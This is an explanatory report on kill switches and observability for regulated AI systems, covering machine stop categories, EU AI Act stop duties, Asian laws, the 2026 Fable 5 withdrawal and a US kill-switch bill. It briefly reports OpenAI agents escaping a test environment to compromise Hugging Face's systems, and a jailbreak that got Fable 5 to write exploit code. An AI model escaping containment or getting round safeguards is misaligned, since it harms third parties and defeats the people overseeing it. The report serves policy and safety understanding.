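# Kill switches and observability requirements for regulated AI systems, and what they demand of system architecture

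## What a kill switch and observability are

A kill switch, or stop control, is any technical or organisational means of halting an AI system or cutting off its ability to act. Observability is how well people outside a system can tell from its recorded signals what it is doing and why. Both ideas are older than modern AI. Emergency stop buttons are standard on factory machines, and the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined observability mathematically around 1960. Lawmakers now want both from AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how legal systems halt dangerous activities, cites a stopping requirement in the European Union's AI Act and a bill before the US Congress titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

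The phrase "kill switch" suggests one machine with one owner and one power supply. Few deployed AI systems look like that.

### A refund agent and the firms behind it

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI system to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The system looks up the order, decides that the shop's policy allows a refund, pays it and emails a confirmation. This system is an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions over several steps by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services.

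The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a database or move money itself, so ordinary software, called the agent program, handles those tasks. The agent program combines the customer's message with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model, which runs on servers in a data centre. The model outputs a short request in an agreed format, such as a request to look up order 4471. The agent program looks up the order, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The next output may be a request to refund €60. The agent program checks this against any limits its programmers set, then calls the payment service and presents a credential, a secret key that proves the caller may spend the shop's money. The payment service queues the refund and pays it later. One more exchange with the model produces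 the email.

Several firms usually control these parts. An AI company trained the model and can withdraw it, while a cloud company may own the servers. The retailer or a software vendor may have written the agent program. The retailer can revoke the credentials, and a payment company runs the queue. No firm sees everything. The AI company can see the text that passes through its model but not whether the money went out, and the payment company can't see the conversation that led to the payment.

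In legal terms, a provider is the firm that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Here the AI company is the provider of the model, a vendor selling the finished refund agent is the provider of that system, and the retailer is the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent around a rented model can be both provider and deployer.

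### Why "off" and "safe" differ

Machine builders worked through the design of stops long before anyone needed to halt an agent. The European Commission, in its guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, explains what an emergency stop has to do. It must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases the device, and the release may only permit a restart, never cause one. The function must work in every operating mode. It is also a back-up to guards and other protections and cannot replace them. (A new regulation takes the directive's place in January 2027 and keeps the requirement.)

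The condition about additional risks is the difficult one, because cutting the power can itself cause an accident. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, summarizes them. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for the refund agent, but only as an analogy, since the standard doesn't cover software.

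| Stop category | In a machine | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power at once | Kill the agent program mid-task |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut power | Take no new cases, finish or reverse the current refund, then shut down |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep power on | Pause the agent with its servers and connections still live |

Category 1 exists because cutting a machine's power removes its best means of stopping, which is braking with the motor. ABB's *Product manual* (2021) for one of its robot arms prescribes category 1 for nearly all safety functions. Motor braking stops the arm in the shortest distance that does not risk overloading its structure, and that distance is repeatable, whereas the friction of a mechanical brake varies. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) warns in *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) that when a vertical robot axis stands still, usually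 only the brake inside the motor holds it up. Wear or a film of oil can weaken that brake enough for the axis to fall on someone underneath. DGUV recommends a controlled stop where the risk assessment permits one, partly to reduce wear on the brakes.

Category 2 is mainly a convenience because a machine that keeps its power restarts faster. But a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again, so the Commission requires the control system to monitor the standstill for as long as it lasts. For the same reason, category 2 does not qualify as an emergency stop. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1, as the motor maker JVL notes in its manual. Some components may need to stay on even after an emergency stop. The Commission's examples are power that keeps a raised part from falling, cooling systems and dust extractors.

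The designer of a kill switch aims for a safe state, a condition in which a halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. A safe state sometimes requires cutting all power, but not always.

Stopping a refund agent abruptly can cause harm, as cutting power to a robot can let an axis fall. Suppose an operator kills the agent program just after it has called the payment service but before it has marked the order as refunded. The refund is now an in-flight action, one already issued but not finished when the stop command arrives. The money goes out, but the order record doesn't show it, so the agent may pay again when it restarts. A controlled stop would let the agent update the record first. Some services should also keep running after the stop, as dust extractors do, including logging and the route by which waiting customers reach a human. Unlike a robot arm at rest, a stopped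 agent may still have payments in another company's queue, where the retailer can't stop them.

### Observability, from control theory to software

In control theory, a system has a state (the numbers that describe its condition at a given moment) and outputs (what sensors can measure). The system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its state.

The state of a train moving at constant speed consists of its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to determine both, because two readings a known time apart also give the speed. A speed sensor alone can't determine the position, since two trains running at 80 km/h, ten kilometres apart, produce identical readings. The general test for linear systems applies to dynamics dx/dt = Ax and measurements y = Cx, where the state x is a list of n numbers. The system is observable exactly when the matrices C, CA, CA², up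 to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of one another, have rank n, meaning that the stack contains n independent rows. For the train, the position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. The speed sensor gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), which have only rank 1 because its readings don't depend on position.

Gilbert (1963) noted a practical consequence, that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs can reveal. A companion property, controllability, holds when inputs can bring the system from any state to any other. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. An inspector who only feeds in test inputs and watches the outputs learns nothing about the rest, however many tests they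 run. The theorem does not apply to language models, which are not linear systems, but the warning about testing from outside still seems relevant.

Software engineers borrowed the word and use it more loosely. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit, describes observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. This version is meant for people who don't have the equations that Kalman's test requires, and it is a matter of degree, with no rank to compute. It does require instrumentation, which is code that emits signals as the system runs. By OpenTelemetry's standard, a program has enough instrumentation when developers can investigate a fault without adding more.

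The signals come in three main forms:

- A log is a timestamped message from one component. The payment module of the refund agent might write "refund of €60 sent, 14:02:07".
- A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of tool calls that fail.
- A trace records the path of a single request through every component that handled it. It consists of spans, each covering one unit of work with its start and end times. For an agent, the useful trace is the linked record of every step in one task, including model calls, tool calls and approvals.

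OpenTelemetry cautions that logs alone usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. The payment log shows that €60 went out at 14:02. The trace connects that payment to the customer's message, the policy document the agent program retrieved, the exact text sent to the model and the request that came back. If someone has tampered with the policy document, an investigator will find the tampering in the trace. The trace still won't show how the model computed the request from that text, so it explains only part of the "why" in the definition of observability.

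### What stopping and observing need from each other

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), uses observability and controllability as the two criteria for judging whether an organisation can handle an AI incident. It links observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment and recovery, which are stages in the guide to handling computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards body. Controllability here means the ability to limit the damage in the situation at hand, which is a looser definition than Kalman's.

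An organisation may be able to observe its system, control it, do both or do neither. Having both is the goal, and a system with neither is unmanaged. If staff can see on a dashboard that wrong refunds are going out but nobody on duty can revoke the payment key, they have observation without control. An organisation that can stop its system but cannot locate the fault tends, according to the Institute, to shut down far more than it needs to.

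The Institute illustrates this with an invented case similar to the refund agent. An attacker hides an instruction in a retailer's database of common questions, and the call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. Returns overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer reports that the model is working normally, and the firm that adapted it for call centres finds nothing wrong in its training logs. Unable to find the cause, the retailer suspends its use of AI. In a better version, monitoring catches the altered entry, the system switches to a backup copy of the database, and service continues. The scenario was written to support a framework, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. But the mechanism is plausible, since operators can limit a shutdown to the faulty part of a system only if they can identify that part.

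Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. It therefore could not have told anyone which agents to shut down. OpenAI took four more days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

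The retailer also needs evidence after the stop to confirm that it worked. When the retailer kills the agent program, the program's logs go silent. The retailer would see the same silence if the logging service had broken, or if a forgotten second copy of the program were still paying refunds and sending its logs elsewhere. Proof that the stop worked has to come from a system that the stop left running, such as the payment company's own record of transfers.

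A system can meet both criteria and the stop can still fail. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, in which an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the button was within reach, so the escalator would fall in the Institute's ideal quadrant. Perez concludes that a kill switch is an institutional practice more than a device. Someone has to have the authority to stop the system, know what evidence justifies stopping it, and act.

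### Four things called a kill switch

People use the one phrase for stops of very different reach. A contract or a bill that calls for a kill switch without naming the scope could mean any of these:

| What stops | In the refund example | Who can do it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The agent program blocks a €900 refund | The retailer or the payment company | The agent, which continues with the case |
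| One agent | Staff end the run handling one customer's case | Whoever operates the agent program | Other runs, serving other customers |
| One deployment | The retailer switches off the refund agent altogether | The retailer, its vendor, or the AI company by closing the account | Other firms' systems built on the same model |
| A model everywhere | The AI company withdraws the model from all users | The AI company | Any copies outside its control |

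The AI Safety Institute wants containment to act on the smallest possible unit. For agents, it suggests letting operators cut off individual external calls, software modules and writes to memory separately. This keeps the rest of the business running, but the operator must know which unit is at fault and have built a control for it in advance. Otherwise, the operator will have to stop more of the system, which may well be the right decision if money is leaving an account.

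The same thing can happen to a provider. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. A retailer whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent when Anthropic withdrew the model, even if the retailer's own system was working properly.

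## What AI laws say about stopping a system

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 was an export-control measure, and the Commerce Department did not need an AI law to issue it. Few AI laws deal with stopping a system. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed provisions, but the main ones do not apply yet. Korea, Vietnam and China have shorter provisions already in effect.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

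The Act requires a stop function only in high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for purposes that the Act lists as needing special safeguards, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and AI systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A credit-scoring system that a lender buys from a software vendor is more clearly high-risk, with the vendor as the provider and the lender as the deployer.

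Article 14(4)(e) requires the vendor to supply a system whose overseers can intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, qualifies this duty in several ways. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor can build a measure into the product, where technically feasible, or identify one for the lender to put in place, or do both. A vendor could therefore argue that it complies without any button, by telling the lender how to disconnect the scoring system from its loan software.

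Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. Under recital 73, which Perez quotes, a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, so the AI should not be able to disable a stop. The overseer should also be able to stop the system "if it does not perform as intended". This means the overseer does not have to wait for harm.

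Before selling the system, the vendor must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use, where the lender can read about the stop button. Public authorities may not operate the button.

The Act does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one, and it lacks the machinery rules' conditions for holding and releasing a stop. When the lender presses stop, the text could require only that the system produce no more scores, or it could also require the lender to hold the loans that the system approved in the past hour and pass waiting applicants to staff. Perez also found no AI law that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

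### Who has to stop a system in use

Other articles require firms or market surveillance authorities to act after a high-risk system has gone on sale. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products already on the market.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
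| Article 20(1) | Provider | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| Article 79 | Authority | A system presents a risk and does not comply | Order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most; step in if the operator fails to |
| Article 82 | Authority | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Require the operator to remove the risk |
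| Article 83 | Authority | Formal faults persist, such as missing documentation | Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system |

The deployer's duty covers risks that arise even when it follows the vendor's instructions. Suppose the lender notices that the system has begun to reject applicants from one district twice as often as before. The lender can see the pattern but cannot inspect the model to find out why, and Perez notes that Article 26(5) gives it no independent means of finding such risks. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities, but the sentence on serious incidents does not require it to suspend use. The lender has to suspend use only if it also has reason to think that continued use may present a risk, as it presumably would in most serious incidents.

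Article 20(1) applies when a system is non-compliant, whether or not it is dangerous. It is also the provision that expressly mentions disabling a system. A vendor that hosts the scoring system can switch it off remotely, but one that delivered a copy to run on the lender's own servers may have no way to do so.

Software rarely goes back to its maker as recalled physical goods do, so Article 3(16) defines recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Withdrawal only prevents further supply. According to Perez, the definition of recall extends the authorities' powers over the market to a system in operation. An authority may set a short deadline, but if it allows the full 15 working days, a lender that scores 1,000 applications a day could score another 15,000 before the recall takes effect. The Act sets the order in which the parties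 inform one another but not the order in which they act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

A dangerous system that complies with the Act is harder to stop across the EU than one that breaks it. When one member state takes justified measures against a non-compliant system, every other member state must restrict it too. For compliant systems, which fall under Article 82, the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified, and it may propose other measures. A compliant system halted in one member state could therefore keep running in another.

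The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved part of this work to Brussels. Where one company or corporate group has built both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it, the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive charge of supervision, with some exceptions such as critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order corrective action, including withdrawal or recall, and enforce the order with periodic penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A lender using another company's system remains under its national authority. (The Commission's separate power under Article 93 to have a general-purpose model withdrawn belongs with government orders against frontier models.)

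### When the provider's role changes hands

The provider must make a system stoppable, but Article 25 can transfer that role to another firm. A firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original company is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

Suppose the lender had rented a general document-analysis service and adapted it to score loan applicants. The lender would then be the provider and be responsible for the stop function, while the original company would still run the software on its own servers. This shifts the duty to the party less able to stop the system, which is Perez's objection to the article. Under the Act, the original company must cooperate with the new provider, but mainly on the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets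 the requirements before it goes on sale.

The European Union's 2026 amendment strengthened the duty to cooperate. It lists what the original company must hand over where relevant, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. Breaches can lead to fines. A list of failure modes would help the lender design a way to stop the system. The lender could also argue that the original company must help it comply with Article 14, though the list does not mention help with halting a live system. The original company has no duty under this rule if it clearly specified that its product was not to become a high-risk system.

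The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and assistance it needs to comply. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. The lender could use that contract to obtain a phone line staffed at night and a promise to cut the service on request, but the Act doesn't require either.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

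The stop requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before, the European Union published the Digital Omnibus in its Official Journal and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

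*Article 26*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on the deployer's duties, gives the same dates. The legislators' reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Articles 79, 82 and 83 are in a different chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 82 will apply to few systems before December 2027.

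Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Under the revised Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to qualify. If the vendor lawfully sells its scoring system to a single lender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to others without adding a stop function, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. How much the exemption matters for AI will depend on what counts as a significant change, since vendors update software far more often than manufacturers redesign a lift or a boiler.

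The AI Act's requirements will apply to AI in machines only through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, to take effect by 2 August 2028. The regulation will then cover both a robot's emergency stop and the human oversight of its AI.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization dates from June 2020, before the current generation of AI. It allows the Minister of Science and ICT to publish minimum protection measures, including an "emergency shutdown", and recommend them to developers and service providers. The head of any central government agency may also request an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A firm that receives such a request must comply unless it has good cause not to.

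Oddly, a firm must activate a shutdown on request but has no duty to build one. Article 60 does not settle whether lacking a shutdown function is good cause for refusing. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to use it.

The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not close this gap. Operators must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of "high-impact" AI must assign people to oversee it, but the Act does not require a way to stop the system. If an investigation finds a breach of these duties, the Minister may order the operator to cease or correct it. Such an order could take a service offline until the operator adds the missing safeguards, but only after the investigation ends. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision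 that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping a system more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. The competent state agency may itself require suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the firm to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of stop responsibilities in any national law surveyed. The law does not define a safe halt or set conditions for restarting.

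Article 35 of Vietnam's law covers systems already running when the law took effect. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state authority may have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. The EU, by contrast, exempts many older systems for as long as their design stays the same.

China's rules grew out of its control of information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Regulators may order a firm to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. These measures stop the content or the service, but the model itself may keep running.

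The 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI, in effect since 15 July, come closer to an operational stop. A provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit functions or stop the service, and must store the relevant records. Perez found no other enacted provision that links stopping a service to preserving evidence. Providers must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service and notify users before it closes. Regulators start with warnings and orders to correct, then suspend new registrations or related services, and finally order the service to stop. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 if people's lives or health have been harmed.

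Most of these triggers depend on what the regulated firm notices and reports. Perez counts only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the firm: imminent harm in Korea, and the authority's own finding of serious risk under Vietnam's transitional rule. Article 82 of the EU Act is arguably a third, because it applies when the authority itself finds that a compliant system is dangerous.

### Voluntary standards

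Several voluntary texts describe stopping a system in more practical terms. MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This threshold is close to the one in recital 73. MANAGE 2.4 also describes a working mechanism, whereas other voluntary texts mainly recommend documentation.

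ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has a guidance annex that lists a rollback plan and the ability to turn features off as items to consider for a failure plan. The standard does not require that anyone be able to stop the system.

Unlike the binding laws, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), a set of rules for the company's own developers, requires them to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each measure would take to reach every endpoint. This propagation delay is the time between issuing a stop command and its taking effect everywhere the system runs. However, the standard is written as if the controls already exist, and as Perez observes, it does not require developers to build them.

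In ethics guidelines published in May 2026, a Chinese standards committee called on service providers to set up emergency intervention mechanisms. Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so its framework for agentic AI was voluntary.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight. A company that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) described the drafting as ongoing. Delays in that work were one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. The finished oversight standard will probably settle much of what "safe state" and "similar procedure" mean in practice.

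### How many laws require a stop

Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law, China's 2023 and 2026 measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. The California act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. Other customers can keep using the system.

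Of the seven laws, only the EU Act, Korea's 2020 provision and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, a licence or a flow of content. Because the EU has postponed Articles 14 and 26, only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions for stopping a system are in effect in December 2026.

These figures depend on what was counted. Perez included instruments written mainly to govern AI, along with technical standards and corporate frameworks. The survey excluded laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a type of output. It therefore omits driverless vehicles, where some of the firmest stopping powers exist. A provision counted if it empowered someone to order an interruption, or required someone to carry one out or make it possible. Measures against a single user and duties to report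 did not count.

The figure of seven in forty understates how common stop requirements are among comparable laws. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. At least ten more, including the NIST framework and the policies of four AI companies, are voluntary and so could not have contained a binding requirement. Perez relied on unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese laws and acknowledges that the list is probably not exhaustive. The finding that only three laws reach a running system is more robust because it does not depend on how many other texts are in the sample, though a law missing from the list could add to the three.

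### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

An overseer under Article 14 has to monitor the system, interpret its output, decide whether to disregard it and, if necessary, press stop. This assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and act in time. The assumption is reasonable for the lender's scoring system, which produces one result per applicant and can wait for a loan officer. But an agent may make many tool calls in a minute, and a harmful one may finish before anyone has read the trace.

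Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. They argue that the Act tacitly relies on three conditions that agents disrupt: one can define a system's boundary when it is deployed, its risks stay fairly stable, and each firm's role is clear.

Their opening example shows why a stop button may be of little use even to an attentive overseer. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office for a month. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to those who asked. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did well at Anthropic. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An overseer might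 have caught the PlayStation, but the discounts would have been harder to catch because each one looked like ordinary trade and the problem was visible only in the total.

Defenders of the Act can argue that it requires an outcome without prescribing an architecture. Article 14 allows any "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, and it requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's autonomy. It does not require a person to approve or even read every step. Buscemi and colleagues translate the article into checks that apply to any technology, such as whether a human operator can take control at any time during operation.

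An agent's developer could satisfy that check with a control at the point where the agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, although its subject is security rather than the AI Act. Every tool call passes through a policy enforcement point, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. It checks whose authority the agent is using, for what task and within what limits, and permits or refuses the call. To stop the agent, an operator could set the enforcement point to refuse every call. The operator wouldn't need to understand the model's reasoning, and the stop would apply from the next call.

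This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can read an agent in real time, but it doesn't solve the vending-machine problem of knowing when to stop. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that the main unresolved gaps include limits on the cumulative effect of an agent's actions and enforcement while the agent runs. They found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, keep them within what that human had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

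An outcome-based rule also needs someone to check the outcome. Buscemi and colleagues divide their checks into controls, which concern processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls. An assessor using them could confirm that an override exists without triggering it while the system was busy, and none of the seven covers whether the system ends up in a safe state.

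Some evidence suggests that agents tend to lack the technical means to be stopped. Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, including 35 with agentic systems in which a stop was possible in principle but absent. In 30 of those, the missing element was technical rather than legal. The sample is small, only six of the 30 involved software agents, and Perez warns that the classification by autonomy is among the study's least reliable. Still, the finding supports requiring providers to build a stop. Of the binding provisions described here, only Article 14 does so.

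The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Until those guidelines or the harmonised standards specify what kind of stop is "appropriate and proportionate", providers of high-risk agents will have to judge for themselves.

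## Government orders to shut down a frontier model

Korea's and Vietnam's powers to stop AI apply to AI systems in general. Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento have proposed powers aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but none of these proposals is law yet. The US government used export controls when it forced two frontier models offline in June 2026.

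### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report and ordered Anthropic to restrict access.

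Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

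Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Fortune* at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed a day after the letter that access was off for all customers. These times give only a loose upper limit on how long the shutdown took to propagate.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The public therefore knows the government's reasons mainly through Anthropic, which disputed them. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the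 same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders could repeat the test because several of the models came from other companies.

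On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, with the large cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the service then passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

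Fable 5 took hours to stop and 19 days to restart. Because the letter lacked detail, Anthropic had to work out with officials, after the stop, what would satisfy them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Why an order about some users stopped everyone

To carry out the order as written, Anthropic would have needed an access layer that checked each user's nationality before passing a request to the model. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

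A provider can guess where a user is from an internet address or a billing record, but neither distinguishes a French engineer living in Ohio from an American neighbor. Nationality is harder still to determine when users come through a business customer. When a shopper writes to a retailer's refund agent, the AI company receives the text under the retailer's key, without the shopper's nationality, which the retailer has never asked for either. To limit a stop to certain nationalities, the retailer would have to verify each shopper's nationality and attach the result to every request, and the AI company's gateway would have to refuse requests without it. If few users had been verified when the order came, the gateway would refuse nearly everyone.

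So the provider would have to check the identity papers of hundreds of millions of people in advance, for an order that may never come. The next order could also depend on something else, such as a user's employer or the type of task. The partial return on 26 June was easier because it depended on which organisation the customer was, which Anthropic already knew. No provider can prepare for every attribute, but it could tell the government beforehand which ones it can enforce and how quickly. Officials would then know whether a narrowly worded order would in practice cut off every user.

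### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop their models and would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order them to do so. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape into Hugging Face's systems. The sponsors also cite the June withdrawal, and they complain in their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

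The details here come from the sponsors' draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
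- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These thresholds would include the largest AI companies and perhaps some large software vendors that build on rented models. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would be outside, however capable its model, and so would a company that kept all its models for internal use. The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The update must take account of the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and how developers make model weights available. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.)

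### What a developer would have to build

The Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring four technical capabilities. The draft names them but does not define them, so the right-hand column gives an engineering interpretation.

| Required capability | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Stop inference, meaning the running of the trained model | An up-to-date list of every place the model runs, including partners' clouds, and a stop command that reaches all of them |
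| Terminate user access | A gateway that can cancel keys and open sessions, including those issued through resellers |
| Suspend an account, user or use pattern | Records that connect one user's several accounts, a detector for the pattern, and a secure way to receive names from the Secretary |
| Shut down the technology | Probably all of the above, plus control over internal copies, scheduled jobs and perhaps training |

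The first two capabilities overlap for an ordinary chatbot but differ for agents. Cancelling every customer's access does not affect an agent run by the developer's own staff, whereas stopping inference leaves the agent program without a model. Neither action recalls an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

A use pattern is harder to suspend than an account. If the Secretary identified a pattern of requests for help in attacking water utilities, the developer would need software that recognises such requests from any account, and the software would sometimes block a utility's own engineers. Anthropic made the same trade-off with its new classifier.

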